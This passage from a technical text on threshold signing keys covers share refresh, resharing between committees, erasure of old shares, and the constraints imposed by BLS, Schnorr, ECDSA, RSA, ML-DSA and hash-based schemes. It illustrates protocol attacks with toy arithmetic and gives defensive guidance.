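Feldman's check has one factor for each commitment the dealer publishes. If a dealer raises the degree of its polynomial and publishes commitments to the extra coefficients, every piece still passes. The sum of all the polynomials then has that higher degree, so the committee needs more shares to sign.

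In the toy committee's refresh, holder 1 dealt 4x. If it deals 4x + x³ instead, holder 2 receives 16 and finds that 64^16 and 61^2·1^4·64^8 are both 66 modulo 103, so it accepts. The new shares, 7, 15 and 1, lie on 5 + x + x³. Four points are needed to determine a cubic, but the committee has only three members. Together they compute 3·7 − 3·15 + 1 = −23, or 11 modulo 17, instead of the key, 5.

Checking the commitments against the joint public key does not reveal the fraud, because the constant term is correct. Only holder 1 knows the extra coefficient needed to undo the damage, so it can demand a ransom for doing so.

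Trail of Bits found ten key-generation programs with this flaw, including the reference implementation of FROST. It found no resharing program with the flaw, but warned that the attack would work against most resharing schemes based on Feldman's commitments. An attack on resharing would do more damage, because the key may already control large sums.

The fix is to count the commitments and reject any list of the wrong length. The Zcash Foundation's FROST library was one of the ten, and *frost-core 3.0.0* now checks the length during a refresh.

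A test signature under the joint public key can catch errors that nobody thought to check for. Exactly t holders should make the signature, because a larger group might succeed even after someone has raised the threshold. But one test is not enough. If holder 1 knew it would do the test with holder 2, it could add x(x − 1)(x − 2) to its polynomial. This term is 0 at 0, 1 and 2, so the test would pass, and only holder 3's share would be useless.

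To test every holder's share, the committee can keep the same c holders in each test and change only the last one. If every group produces a valid signature, all the shares lie on one polynomial of degree c. A 3-of-5 committee needs three tests, with holders 1, 2 and 3, then 1, 2 and 4, then 1, 2 and 5. The committee should sign a message that no verifier would act on, because the signature will remain valid for as long as the key does.

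### Certificates of completion

*ChillDKG* (Ruffing and Nick), a draft standard for generating shared Bitcoin keys, replaces the confirmations with signatures that participants can pass on. Each participant signs the transcript, which records the threshold, the participants' identities, the commitments and the encrypted pieces. A participant treats the session as successful only once it has signatures from all n participants on the same transcript. Together, these signatures form a success certificate.

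The same rule would defeat E's trick in a resharing. A and B would switch only after receiving E's signature, and they could then forward the whole certificate to C and D. C and D would switch too, whatever E had told them, because E's signature shows that E accepted the transcript.

If E doesn't send its signature to anyone, nobody switches. But C cannot tell whether A has received E's signature, so Ruffing and Nick forbid participants to treat silence, or even an error, as proof that the session failed. Participants must keep their secrets because someone may present a certificate later.

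A certificate can also get lost. If only one participant has it and that participant's disk fails, the others may never learn that the session succeeded. Ruffing and Nick advise collecting signed confirmations from everyone before using a new key. In a resharing, the old holders should collect these confirmations before they erase anything.

The signatures must cover everything the participants need to agree on. In December 2024, *BIP Draft* (Ruffing, 2024) announced a fix for a vulnerability in ChillDKG, whose signatures had not covered the entire message.

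The transcript includes the encrypted pieces, so a participant who missed the end of a session can recompute its share with its long-term secret key. A committee that refreshes its shares could safely allow this recovery only if the holders regularly updated their decryption keys, as in Groth's protocol.

A certificate can show that a handover succeeded, but not that it failed. If E withholds its signature and the others start again, E could still complete the first attempt by releasing its signature while the second is under way. A broadcast channel with a deadline avoids this because everyone sees the same list of signatures when the deadline passes. Oasis uses its blockchain for this purpose.

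A public ledger can coordinate holders who are offline during the refresh. *Proactive Threshold Wallets With Offline Devices*, by Kondi, Magri and colleagues, describes a method for 2-of-n wallets. Two holders prepare a refresh while they sign a transaction, and tie the refresh to the random value R in that signature. Everyone switches to the new shares when the signature appears on the ledger. If one of the two quits before the signature is complete, the signature never appears and nobody switches. A holder who has missed several refreshes can catch up later.

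The method adds 200 bytes of communication and increases computation by less than 25%. For higher thresholds, Kondi and colleagues prove that, even with a ledger, no protocol can guarantee a unanimous outcome if only t holders are online and all but one of them may be corrupt. A larger committee therefore needs either an honest majority or all its members to take part.

### How long to keep the old shares

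Keeping the old shares until the outcome is certain protects the owners from losing the key, but it gives a thief more time to collect those shares than erasing them immediately would. A two-stage switch keeps both the old and new shares for a short time.

Silence Laboratories' *KeyRefresh with Reconcile Protocol* describes a refresh protocol for a key shared between a phone and a cloud server. The phone saves its new share in a "staged" slot and leaves the old one in the "current" slot. After an exchange with the server, it either moves the new share to the current slot or discards it. If the app crashes before doing either, it can repeat the exchange at the next launch.

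An intruder who arrives while both slots are full gets shares from two epochs. In the earlier example of a 3-of-5 committee that refreshes weekly, keeping every old share for one extra day raises the five-year risk of theft from 0.26% to about 0.38%, and keeping it for an extra week raises the risk to about 2%.

Without the one-day delay, one cheater or software fault could destroy the key at any of the 260 refreshes. The delay is worth the added risk of theft, but it needs a fixed limit.

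### An order of steps

For a committee of institutions with a broadcast channel, the following order limits both risks:

1. The old holders sign a description of the handover, with its number, the members of both committees, the new threshold and the joint public key.
2. They publish their dealings. Everyone checks the number of commitments, compares them with the public values of the old shares and the joint public key, and rejects any bad dealing.
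3. Each new holder saves its new share without overwriting an old one, reads it back from the disk and takes part in the test signatures.
4. The new holders sign the full transcript and broadcast their signatures before a deadline. If any signature is missing, everyone discards the new shares and keeps using the old ones.
5. If the certificate is complete, the holders sign only with the new shares. Each new holder then broadcasts a confirmation that it has stored its share and the certificate.
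6. The old holders erase their shares once 2c + 1 new holders have confirmed, where c is the new committee's corruption bound. Even if c of them are lying, the other c + 1 can sign.

In a 3-of-5 committee, step 6 requires all five confirmations, so one silent member can delay the erasure. A 3-of-7 committee also needs five confirmations, so it can manage without two members. But it gives a thief 35 possible groups of three members to target instead of 10, which raises the five-year risk of theft in the example from 0.26% to about 0.9%.

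A cheater can still block the handover in step 4 by refusing to sign. The delay helps an attacker who has already stolen some of the old shares, because those shares stay useful until a refresh succeeds. The committee should agree in advance to restart the handover without any member who misses a set number of deadlines.

The software may also contain flaws that none of these steps catches. In July 2026, an audit of AnvoIO's library, the third that year, found a way to bypass authentication during resharing. Nobody can prove that no copy of a share survives, so the new committee has to trust the old holders when they say they completed step 6.

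## Old shares that are not destroyed

Resharing prevents the old shares from combining with the new ones, but it does not cancel them. After the toy committee passes its key to the 3-of-5 committee, former holders 1 and 2 can still use their old shares, 6 and 7, to compute the key as 2·6 − 7 = 5.

The former holders can also sign without reconstructing the key. Suppose they sign the message from the first signing example, with the same random numbers, 4 and 9, and the same challenge, 6. Former holder 1 contributes 4 + 6·2·6 = 76, or 8 modulo 17. Former holder 2 contributes 9 + 6·(−1)·7 = −33, or 1 modulo 17. The sum is 9, the same signature the committee made before it refreshed its shares. It verifies under the public key 93, and a verifier cannot tell which committee made it.

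An old quorum, meaning t or more members of an earlier committee who still have their shares from the same epoch, can use the key as fully after a refresh as before it. *FIPS 204-Compatible Threshold ML-DSA via Shamir Nonce DKG* states that old shares become useless after a refresh, but this is true only of fewer than t shares from the same epoch.

Raising the threshold does not help. The new committee needs three members to sign, but the two former holders still have two points on the old line, which are enough to determine it. Zhang, Chee and colleagues (2012), in *Threshold changeable secret sharing schemes revisited*, point out this weakness in many earlier schemes for changing a threshold, including schemes that redistribute the shares.

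In Zhang and colleagues' own scheme, a dealer withholds a value that the holders need to recover the secret, and publishes it only when it is time for them to do so. Which value the dealer publishes depends on the threshold at that time. This works for a secret that the holders recover once. If the threshold has to rise again afterwards, Zhang and colleagues consider a new secret inevitable, which for a signing key would mean a new public key.

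No resharing protocol can stop an old committee from signing if its members kept everything they had on their last day in office. The committee could sign without outside help that day, and verifiers still check signatures the same way. A committee could require one permanent outside party to contribute to every signature, but that party could block all signatures and would have to guard its own secret for as long as the key is in use.

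### How many holders must erase

An old committee is harmless once at most t − 1 of its shares survive, so at least n − t + 1 holders must erase theirs:

| Old committee | Shares that may survive | Holders who must erase |
|---|---|---|
| 2-of-3 | 1 | 2 |
| 3-of-5 | 2 | 3 |
| 4-of-5 | 3 | 2 |
| 5-of-5 | 4 | 1 |
| 3-of-7 | 2 | 5 |
| 10-of-19 | 9 | 10 |
| 34-of-100 | 33 | 67 |

The last column also gives the number of lost shares that would destroy the key while the committee is in office. A 5-of-5 committee is easy to retire because it takes only one honest member who destroys their share, but one broken disk would also make the key unusable.

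If an attacker has copied a share, the copy survives after the holder erases the original. When an attacker has stolen two shares from a 3-of-5 committee, the most the corruption bound allows, the other three holders must all erase theirs. This is why the proofs require every honest holder to erase, not just any n − t + 1 holders.

Every refresh leaves behind another set of old shares. A 3-of-5 committee that refreshes weekly for five years has to carry out 1,300 erasures. If each erasure independently has a 1% chance of failing, the chance that three or more fail in at least one epoch is about 0.26%, by the same arithmetic as for weekly break-ins. If each has a 5% chance of failing, this rises to 26%. The same holders may also fail to erase their shares every time. If three holders have backup systems that save every share, a thief who reaches those backups will find three shares from each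 epoch, enough to reconstruct the key.

After a refresh, leftover shares mainly help thieves, because the holders can still sign with their new shares. After a change of committee, leftover shares also give former members signing power they should no longer have. aragirtas, who led a report by Obol and Nethermind Research on Ethereum validators with shared keys, notes that members who have left have nothing at stake.

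The report proposes a limit on departures as a second safeguard. If a committee has threshold t and up to f of its members may be malicious, at most t − f − 1 members may ever leave. Before one more leaves, the remaining members must retire the key. For example, a 3-of-4 committee with one malicious member may lose only one member. If a second leaves, the two former members and the malicious one have three shares from the original committee, so they could sign even if the current committee has six members and a threshold of 4.

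The rule works only if the threshold is well above the number of malicious members. A 14-of-20 committee with up to six malicious members could lose seven members, but a 3-of-5 committee with up to two could lose none. The limit applies for the whole life of the key, so the committee can never replace all its founding members. The rule is therefore no substitute for erasure if the owners cannot retire the key.

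Staggered departures help if members erase their old shares while they remain in office. If all five members of a 3-of-5 committee leave together, any three who keep their last shares still form a quorum. If only two leave at each handover, they need a third share from the same epoch. The members who stayed should have erased theirs, so at least one of them would have to break the rules while still answerable to the committee.

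### Other data that reveals an old share

Lim (2008), in *The Paradigm of Partial Erasures*, proves Ostrovsky and Yung's point that protection against a mobile adversary is impossible without erasure. If holders keep everything, an attacker can break into t − 1 holders in one epoch and t − 1 others in the next, and copy their shares from the first epoch. The attacker then has 2(t − 1) matching shares, which is at least the threshold t whenever t is 2 or more.

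Deleting the old share is not enough, because an intruder may be able to recompute it from data left over from the refresh. PIVOT, by Sharma and Srivastava, also has the servers erase the shares of zero they received, the random numbers behind their old commitments and any temporary data from the refresh. In the toy refresh, holder 1 received or kept the values 4, 9 and 2, and its new share was 6. An intruder who finds all four numbers can subtract the first three from 6 to get −9, which is 8 modulo 17, the old share.

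Random numbers from signing sessions are just as sensitive. Former holder 1 contributed 8 to the signature above, using the random number 4, the challenge 6 and the weight 2. Anyone who recorded the contribution and later finds the 4 can subtract it and divide by 6·2 to get the share, which is 4/12, or 6 modulo 17.

### Why erasure is difficult

An operating system may copy a share from memory to disk when memory runs short, and it saves the entire memory when the machine hibernates. Backup software copies the disk. A drive that detects a failing sector moves the data elsewhere and stops using the sector, but the old contents may remain readable. Flash drives usually write a changed file to a new location, so a program that tries to overwrite a share may leave the original in place.

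Lim describes the problems that the usual methods of destroying data had in 2008. Overwriting a 100-gigabyte drive seven times took days and did not reach sectors that the drive had taken out of use. Strong magnets could miss data on newer disks and had no effect on flash memory. Shredding could leave readable data if the pieces were larger than one 512-byte block, about 1/125 of an inch across. An Ed25519 share is 32 bytes, so one block could hold 16 shares.

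In *How to Protect Yourself without Perfect Shredding*, Canetti, Eiger and colleagues (2008) designed a way to protect secrets when erasure is incomplete. They store each secret in a longer, redundant form that a program can still compute with, but that becomes useless once part of it is erased. If erasure leaves 99% of the data intact, the missing 1% must contain at least as many bits as the share. A 32-byte share therefore needs at least 3,200 bytes of storage, which a signing committee can easily provide.

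This helps with faint traces on a disk, but not with a complete copy in a backup. Lim also cautions that the model may not capture failures caused by the operating system, such as when it copies memory to disk.

Holders can avoid some of these problems by never backing up their shares. The committee can restore lost shares through the repair protocol, as long as no more than n − t holders lose theirs at once. If a holder needs to store a share on an ordinary disk, it can encrypt the share and keep the encryption key in a separate device. Destroying that key makes every encrypted copy unreadable, including those in forgotten backups. This method is called cryptographic erase, and NIST (2025) expanded its guidance on it in the latest revision of its standard for clearing storage media.

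None of this stops a holder who wants to keep a copy. An Ed25519 share is at most 76 digits long, so it fits on a slip of paper.

### What evidence can show

Contributing to a test signature proves that a holder still has a share, but no test can show that it has erased every copy. Evidence of erasure covers only a particular device or procedure. The July 2025 draft of NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* describes sanitisation as making access to data infeasible "for a given level of effort". If a key has to last for decades, that level should be high, because an attacker may examine an old disk later with better equipment.

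According to Blancco, a company that sells erasure software, certificates under the new standard should record the device's manufacturer, model and serial number, and how the operator cleared it. These records are useful for tracking disks, but a share is a number that may also have been stored on other disks.

Hardware security modules, tamper-resistant devices that store keys and compute with them internally, can give better evidence that a share has been deleted. In a handover, the old holders can encrypt their pieces so that only the new holder's module can read them. The module combines the pieces into a share and signs with it, without showing the share to its operators. If the module cannot export the share, there is only one copy to delete.

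However, many modules allow exports so that owners can back up their keys to a second module or store them encrypted on a disk. A deletion record from the first module does not cover those copies. The committee therefore has to inspect the export and backup settings before the share exists, which may be years before anyone deletes it.

Attested deletion lets others check some of this remotely. The device signs a statement about the software it is running, and others compare that software with a program they have reviewed. If the program never releases the share and erases it at the end of the epoch, the statement is good evidence that the holder followed the procedure. This evidence still depends on the manufacturer and the hardware. If researchers discover in 2030 that intruders could read that device model's memory, a statement signed in 2027 will not show whether anyone did.

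Witnesses can check a module's serial number and watch it being shredded, but this doesn't show whether someone copied its share earlier. Their evidence is much stronger if they also watched the operators set up the module with exports disabled, and if seals and access logs cover the time in between. For a 3-of-5 committee, destroying three modules with such a history would leave the old committee with too few shares to sign, even if the other two members cheated.

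Witnessed destruction is too slow for weekly refreshes, but it is practical when a committee changes every few years. A committee could use attested deletion for each refresh and destroy departing members' modules in front of witnesses. To deter misuse of old shares, members' contracts could also make them liable for it after they leave.

### Holders who are offline during a refresh

A wallet owner may keep one share on a phone, one on a laptop and one with a cryptocurrency exchange, and rarely have all three online together. In *Refresh When You Wake Up*, Kondi, Magri and colleagues (2019) wanted to let any t holders refresh while the others catch up later. Earlier protocols required either an honest majority or every holder to be online, so a group large enough to sign could still be too small to refresh.

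Deciding when to erase an old share is difficult. Suppose holders 1, 2 and 3 have the shares 6, 7 and 8, and refresh them by adding 3x, which would give 9, 13 and 0 modulo 17. Holder 3 is offline and holder 1 is corrupt. Holder 1 breaks off the protocol, so holder 2 concludes that the refresh has failed and keeps its 7. Later, holder 1 tells holder 3 that the refresh succeeded, and holder 3 replaces its 8 with 0. If holder 1 now disappears, the two honest holders compute 3·7 − 2·0 = 21, or 4 modulo 17, instead of the key, 5, so the key is lost although enough honest holders remain to sign.

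The same thing can happen after a successful refresh. If holders 1 and 2 switch to their new shares and erase everything else before holder 3 can get the update, holder 3 still has its old share, 8. If holder 1 then fails, holder 2's 13 and holder 3's 8 cannot be used together either. It is unsafe for holder 2 to keep the update for holder 3 unencrypted, because anyone who finds the slope 3 next to the new share 13 can compute the old share as 13 − 2·3 = 7. It is safer to encrypt the update for holder 3, leave it where holder 3 will find it, and erase the unencrypted copy.

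Kondi and colleagues therefore require unanimous erasure, meaning either all honest holders eventually move to the new shares and erase the old ones, or none do. They do not require every refresh to succeed, because a corrupt participant can always refuse to take part.

Posting the update on a public ledger would let all holders agree on whether to switch to the new shares, but a thief could use it to update stolen shares. One protocol for 2-of-n wallets therefore sends the update privately, and holders switch once a transaction signature with a particular random value R appears on the ledger. The shares are points on a line, and the update changes the line's slope. Before the two online holders finish the transaction signature, they jointly sign a statement that links the change of slope to R, and send the change and the signed statement to the offline holders.

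A corrupt holder cannot invent an update for the offline devices, because the statement needs both online holders. If the honest holder does not receive the completed statement, it refuses to finish the transaction. If the corrupt holder obtains the finished signature and withholds it, nobody switches to the new shares until the corrupt holder posts it, and then everybody does.

The protocol needs no additional round of messages. Kondi and colleagues added it to two existing ECDSA systems, where it increased computation by 14% and 24%.

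A device that has been off for several days applies the waiting updates in order. Prakash (2024) warns in *Offline Proactive Refresh* that it cannot catch up if even one is missing. A long absence also weakens the protection, because a thief who steals a sleeping laptop and its decryption key can apply the waiting updates and obtain the laptop's share for every epoch it missed.

### Why this fails for higher thresholds

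Kondi and colleagues proved that, for thresholds above 2, holders cannot refresh a key with only t of them taking part if t − 1 of those may be corrupt, even with a trusted set-up. The opposite had seemed likely, because holders can generate a new key with the same number taking part and the same number corrupt.

In a 3-of-4 committee of A, B, C and D, an attacker may control two holders at a time. A, B and C refresh while D is offline. If A and B are corrupt but follow the protocol with C, C sees a successful refresh and switches to its new share. D must then be able to switch too, even if A and B never send it anything. So C's data from the refresh, D's old data and the ledger must together be enough to work out D's new share.

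An attacker can use this by controlling C and D on Monday. The attacker copies D's data, gives up control of D, keeps control of C during the refresh, and breaks into A on Tuesday. The attacker then has the new shares of A and C and can work out D's new share using the copied data. This yields three matching shares, although the attacker never controlled more than two holders at once. In a 2-of-n wallet, the attacker may control only one holder at a time and so cannot get both C's refresh data and D's old data.

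### Refresh with a dishonest majority

Institutions can all come online for a refresh, so they could choose a higher threshold than an honest majority allows. A 4-of-5 committee keeps the key safe from three corrupt members, and only two members have to erase their shares when the committee retires. But the two honest members could not sign without help from two of the corrupt ones, and any two members could destroy the key by deleting their shares.

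Earlier refresh protocols did not protect such a committee. Dolev, ElDefrawy and colleagues (2016) report in *Brief Announcement* that an attacker who controlled one more holder than those protocols allowed could get the secret by reading data alone. They published the first refresh protocol that keeps a secret safe from a corrupt majority. In *Proactive Secure Multiparty Computation with a Dishonest Majority*, Eldefrawy, Ostrovsky and colleagues extended this kind of protection from storing secrets to computing with them.

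Dolev and colleagues' protocol protects less well against holders who actively cheat. If it must also restore the shares of e holders who lost them, fewer than n/2 − e of the corrupt holders may cheat, while the rest may only leak data. With nine holders and one lost share, at most three may cheat. In this version, cheaters can also stop the refresh from finishing. The traffic for a single key grows as n⁴, which matters little for a small committee.

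Another weakness is that *Feldman's Verifiable Secret Sharing for a Dishonest Majority* allows some honest holders to abort while others finish, although it guarantees that all honest holders who finish have consistent shares. If that happens while a committee is creating a new key, it can discard everything and start again. In a refresh, no member can erase an old share until every member has confirmed, so a single silent member could prolong an epoch. A 4-of-5 committee could reshare the key without one such member, but not without two.

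## How the signature scheme limits refresh and resharing

Owners who cannot change a verifier's public key usually cannot change its signature scheme either, and shares are much harder to replace in some schemes than in others. The methods described so far rely on two properties of the toy key. First, the holders know the modulus, 17, so they can divide by any number except 0. Second, the signature formula uses the key only inside a sum, so each holder can compute its own part. BLS and Schnorr signatures have both properties, while the other schemes in this section lack at least one or add a further requirement.

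### BLS and Schnorr signatures

BLS signatures, named after Boneh, Lynn and Shacham, are the simplest case. The signer turns the message into a point on an elliptic curve and multiplies that point by the key. In a committee, each holder multiplies the point by its own share, and anyone can combine the results with Lagrange weights. Signing uses no random numbers, so the holders have only their shares and communication keys to replace. The Internet Computer's subnets sign with BLS keys and reshare them when nodes change.

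Schnorr keys are also single numbers modulo a public prime. *Dynamic-FROST* (Cimatti, De Sclavis and colleagues, 2025) combines the FROST signing protocol with CHURP, the handover protocol that temporarily raises the threshold. One of the paper's examples is a blockchain whose validators jointly sign each block and change from time to time.

FROST shares the key with a one-variable polynomial and CHURP with a two-variable one, so the committee has to convert its shares once, before the first handover. In the toy committee, whose shares are 6, 7 and 8, holders 1 and 2 extend their shares to random polynomials, such as 6 + 2y + 4y² and 7 + 2y + 5y². These two polynomials determine the whole two-variable polynomial, and the protocol gives holder 3 three values of its own polynomial, 16, 2 and 0. Holder 3 computes 3·16 − 3·2 + 0 = 42, or 8 modulo 17. This matches its existing share, so holder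 3 accepts the conversion.

Cimatti and colleagues describe their protocol as the first for Schnorr signatures that can change both the committee and the threshold without a trusted party. Splitting each share, a method published in 1997, already does this for any key shared with Shamir's polynomials, without conversion. Their new contribution is a complete protocol with its own security argument.

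Dynamic-FROST's security theorem covers an attacker who controls up to t − 1 holders in each epoch and can get messages of its choice signed. Such an attacker should not be able to forge a signature on any other message. The theorem assumes that the attacker chooses which holders to control in advance, although CHURP alone also withstands an attacker who chooses them as the protocol runs. The theorem also relies on the assumptions behind KZG commitments, and Dynamic-FROST omits CHURP's fallback for when KZG fails.

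The proof runs an imagined forger twice, with the same R but different challenges, and computes the key from the two forgeries. In the toy committee, the R of 76 gives z = 9 for the challenge 6 and z = 12 for the challenge 10, so the key is (12 − 9)/(10 − 6) = 3/4, or 5 modulo 17. This is supposed to contradict CHURP's secrecy. But the proof simulates the t honest holders using their real shares, which are enough to compute the key without any forger. Proofs for FROST itself avoid this by simulating an honest signer without its share. The same technique would probably work here, but the published proof does not use it.

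Dynamic-FROST also stops signing until the next epoch if a holder misbehaves during a signing session. With weekly epochs, one such holder could block signatures for most of a week. Cimatti and colleagues suggest replacing FROST with ROAST, a variant that completes a signature whenever t holders cooperate, but they leave this to future work.

### Random numbers left over from an earlier epoch

In FROST, share holders can save a round of messages by preparing their random numbers, or nonces, before they know what they will sign. A refresh changes the shares but not these stored nonces, so an intruder who copies a nonce in one epoch can use it to find a share in the next.

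Suppose an intruder copies an unused nonce from holder 1, leaves before the refresh and then breaks into holder 2. If holder 1 signs with the old nonce, the intruder can subtract it from holder 1's contribution and work out the new share, as in the earlier example of a former holder. Together with holder 2's share, this gives the key, although the intruder never controlled two holders at once. (In the full protocol, the intruder needs both numbers of a nonce pair.)

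Holders should therefore erase all unused nonces at each refresh and withdraw the matching published commitments. Dynamic-FROST generates new nonces after every handover, but Cimatti and colleagues give no explicit rule for unused nonces from before the handover.

### ECDSA

An ECDSA key is also one number modulo a public prime, so holders can refresh or reshare it with the usual methods. Signing is harder because the formula multiplies the key by a second secret. A signature contains s = k·(h + r·x), where x is the key, h is a hash of the message, k is a secret number chosen anew for each signature, and r is a public value computed from k. (Textbooks usually write 1/k where this formula has k.) Each signer has only a share of k and a share of x, so the signers must multiply numbers that they cannot show one another.

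Many protocols do this with Paillier encryption, which lets others compute with an encrypted number. Holder 1 encrypts its part of k under its own Paillier key. Holder 2 multiplies the encrypted number by its part of x, adds a random mask and returns the result. Holder 1 decrypts the result to get a masked product. The two holders then have numbers that add up to the product they need, and neither has learned the other's part.

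These Paillier keys can stay in use after a refresh, which can let an attacker recover the signing key even though its shares have changed. Suppose an attacker copies holder 1's Paillier key in one epoch and controls holder 2 in the next. The two holders sign a message with h = 4 and r = 3, and their parts of k are 4 and 9. The attacker decrypts holder 1's 4, adds holder 2's 9 and gets k = 13. The finished signature is s = 13·(4 + 3·5) = 247, or 9 modulo 17. Dividing 9 by 13 gives 2 modulo 17, so the signing key is (2 − 4)/3, which is 5 modulo 17.

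The threshold ECDSA protocol that Canetti, Gennaro and colleagues published in 2020 replaces the Paillier keys when it refreshes the shares. It also replaces related numbers that each holder uses to check the others' proofs, because anyone who knows the secret factors of these numbers can fake a proof. Finding the large primes for these keys usually takes much longer than adding shares of zero. Canetti, Gennaro and colleagues proved the protocol secure against a mobile adversary, which makes ECDSA one of the better-studied cases despite its more complicated formula.

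Other ECDSA protocols replace Paillier encryption with oblivious transfer, which leaves each pair of holders with long-term secrets that they also have to renew.

### RSA

An RSA public key contains a number N, the product of two secret primes. The owner signs by raising the message to a secret power d and taking the remainder modulo N. In a toy version, N is 3·11 = 33 and d is 7, so the signature on 2 is 2^7 = 128, or 29 modulo 33. The verifier cubes 29 and gets 2 modulo 33, which matches the message.

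The powers of 2 repeat every 10 steps modulo 33, so 2^7, 2^17 and 2^77 all leave a remainder of 29. The holders can't use this to simplify their shares by calculating them modulo 10, because anyone who knows the number 10 can work out d from the public key. They must use ordinary whole numbers, so they can no longer replace a fraction in a Lagrange weight with a whole number, as they could modulo 17. Their shares may also grow with every refresh, because nothing reduces them.

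Frankel, Gemmel and colleagues solved this in *Optimal-resilience proactive public-key cryptosystems* (1997) by switching between polynomial and additive shares. Polynomial shares let any t holders sign, while additive shares add up to the secret and are easier to randomise. Frankel, MacKenzie and Yung set out a later version step by step in *Adaptively-Secure Optimal-Resilience Proactive RSA* (1999).

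For three holders, the dealer makes every share a multiple of 3! = 6, so that multiplying it by a Lagrange weight always gives a whole number. The secret itself must be a multiple of 6² = 36. The dealer can replace the exponent 7 with 77, publish 5 of it and share the remaining 72 through the line 72 + 30x. The shares are 102, 132 and 162. Holders 1 and 2 then refresh them as follows:

| | Holder 1 | Holder 2 | Public |
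|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial share | 102 | 132 | |
| Share times its weight | 204 | −132 | |
| Random piece for holder 1 | 40 | 31 | |
| Random piece for holder 2 | 25 | 12 | |
| Remainder, which the holder publishes | 139 | −175 | −36 |
| New additive share | 71 | 37 | −36 |

Holder 1's new additive share is 40 + 31 = 71, and holder 2's is 25 + 12 = 37. With the public −36, they still add up to 72.

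To return to polynomial shares, each of the two divides its additive share by 36 and publishes the remainder, 35 for holder 1 and 1 for holder 2. Each has 36 left and deals it to all three holders with a new polynomial, such as 36 + 12x and 36 + 42x. The public numbers −36, 35 and 1 add up to 0. If they did not, every holder would add their sum to its share. The new shares are 126, 180 and 234, which lie on 72 + 54x. Holders 1 and 3, for example, can combine their shares to get 189 − 117 = 72.

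The holders draw the random pieces from a fixed range and put any excess into the public remainder, so the shares do not keep growing. In practice, the pieces are far larger than the key, so the remainder reveals almost nothing about it. The others identify any holder who cheats and restart without that holder, so c cheaters can cause at most c restarts. Each pair of holders also renews the set-up for its zero-knowledge proofs at every refresh.

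The 1999 protocol tolerates nearly half the holders being corrupt, even if the attacker chooses which holders to corrupt while the protocol is running. The published paper only summarises the security proof.

Two other approaches keep additive shares throughout. In *Proactive RSA*, by Frankel, Gemmell and colleagues, the dealer splits the key many times over and gives each additive share to a small group of servers, so that enough copies survive. Rabin calculates in *A Simplified Approach to Threshold and Proactive RSA* that each server in a 5-of-10 committee would then need key material about 106 times as long as N. Rabin's method gives each server one additive share about twice as long as N, and backs it up by secret-sharing it among all the servers.

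Rabin's refresh needs no zero-knowledge proofs, but every additive share has to contribute to each signature. If a holder is offline, the simplest version has the others reconstruct its share in public. An attacker could therefore expose shares by disconnecting holders, without breaking into them. Rabin also describes a version that recovers the missing share in separate parts, each kept private.

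A badly designed scheme can leak the key during refresh and signing. In *On the Insecurity of Proactive RSA*, Jarecki and Saxena (2010) attacked URSA, a system that used a shared RSA key to control access to wireless networks. They showed that corrupt members could recover the whole key over time, even if there were no more of them than URSA was supposed to tolerate. The signing protocol leaked a little information about the key, and the corrupt members could manipulate the protocol so that the leaks added up. Refreshing the shares didn't prevent this because the leaked information was about the key itself.

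An RSA key is much easier to share if the holders never refresh their shares. Jarecki and Saxena note that in a threshold scheme by Shoup, signing takes each holder about as much work as producing an ordinary RSA signature. Gennaro, Halevi and colleagues (2008) adapted Shoup's scheme so that existing holders can admit new ones without a central authority.

### ML-DSA and the need for small numbers

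An ML-DSA signing key consists of two lists of small numbers, s₁ and s₂. In the ML-DSA-65 version, each number lies between −4 and 4, while the arithmetic is modulo 8,380,417. The owner multiplies s₁ by a public table of numbers, A, and adds s₂ to get the public key. Without s₂, anyone could find s₁ by solving linear equations. A signature contains z = y + c·s₁, where y is a list of random numbers and c is the challenge. Verifiers reject a signature if any number in z is too large, so the signer often has to try several times.

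The threshold scheme proposed in January 2026 shares both lists with Shamir's polynomials. Only the key has to be small, so the shares can be any numbers modulo 8,380,417, and adding shares of zero works as usual. The holders must refresh their shares of both lists. Otherwise, an attacker who gradually collected t shares of s₂ could compute s₂ and then solve for s₁. (The public key leaves out some low-order digits, but signatures reveal them.)

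Each pair of holders has a secret seed for calculating the masks that hide their contributions, and these seeds need renewing too. If they aren't renewed, an attacker who copied all of one holder's seeds could remove the mask from a later contribution and find that holder's new share of s₂.

The holders also prepare shares of y before signing. *FIPS 204-Compatible Threshold ML-DSA via Shamir Nonce DKG* warns that signing may fail if a refresh happens between these two steps. The sum is still correct if every signer has switched to its new key share, because y and the key have separate polynomials, but it is wrong if only some have switched. Even when signing works, a stolen share of y can reveal a new key share, just as a stolen nonce can in FROST, so the holders should discard their shares of y at every refresh.

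Checking the refresh is also a problem. Feldman's commitments hide a coefficient in an exponent, but multiplying a coefficient by A does not hide it, since anyone can solve for it. Lattice commitments combined with zero-knowledge proofs could replace Feldman's method. The proposed refresh has no check, so one cheater could change the key. The paper describes the refresh as a sketch and leaves its analysis against a mobile adversary to future work. The measured times, such as 5.8 milliseconds for a 3-of-5 signature with a trusted hardware coordinator, are for signing.

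Refresh is harder still in schemes that need the shares to be small. If a share lies between −4 and 4 and a refresh adds a random number from the same range, a thief who finds that the new share is 8 knows that the old one was 4. The shares also grow with repeated refreshes, and after 260 weekly refreshes their standard deviation would rise from 2.6 to about 42. Larger random numbers would hide the old share better but make the new one grow faster, until the signatures exceeded the size limit. Other threshold schemes for ML-DSA keep the Lagrange-like weights small, which in practice limits them to thresholds of at most 6.

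### Hash-based signatures

The private key of a hash-based scheme such as SLH-DSA, another NIST standard, is essentially a random seed. The signer hashes the seed to generate many secret values, then hashes those repeatedly to build a tree whose top is the public key. A signature reveals some of the values, and the verifier hashes them to reach the top of the tree.

Holders can split the seed into Shamir shares and refresh them by adding shares of zero, but they can't sign by working separately on their shares and combining the results. That works in the toy Schnorr scheme because 64^(6 + 7) equals 64^6·64^7, but the hash of 6 + 7 has no useful connection to the hashes of 6 and 7. The holders would have to either assemble the seed on one machine, which defeats the purpose of threshold signing, or compute every hash jointly through a general protocol for calculating with secret inputs. Joint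 computation would be extremely slow because an SLH-DSA signature takes from about a hundred thousand to a few million hash computations.

A dealer could avoid the joint hashing by computing all the secret values in advance and sharing each one separately. To sign, the holders would reveal only their shares of the values needed. They could refresh their shares with zero-sharing, but their storage would grow with the number of future signatures. The dealer would know every secret, and the holders would have no equivalent of Feldman's check to catch a false refresh.

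This approach is most practical for schemes that allow a limited number of signatures, each made with a different one-time key. A new committee would have to know which one-time keys its predecessor had used. If both committees signed with the same one-time key, an attacker could combine the signatures to forge another.

### Isogeny-based keys

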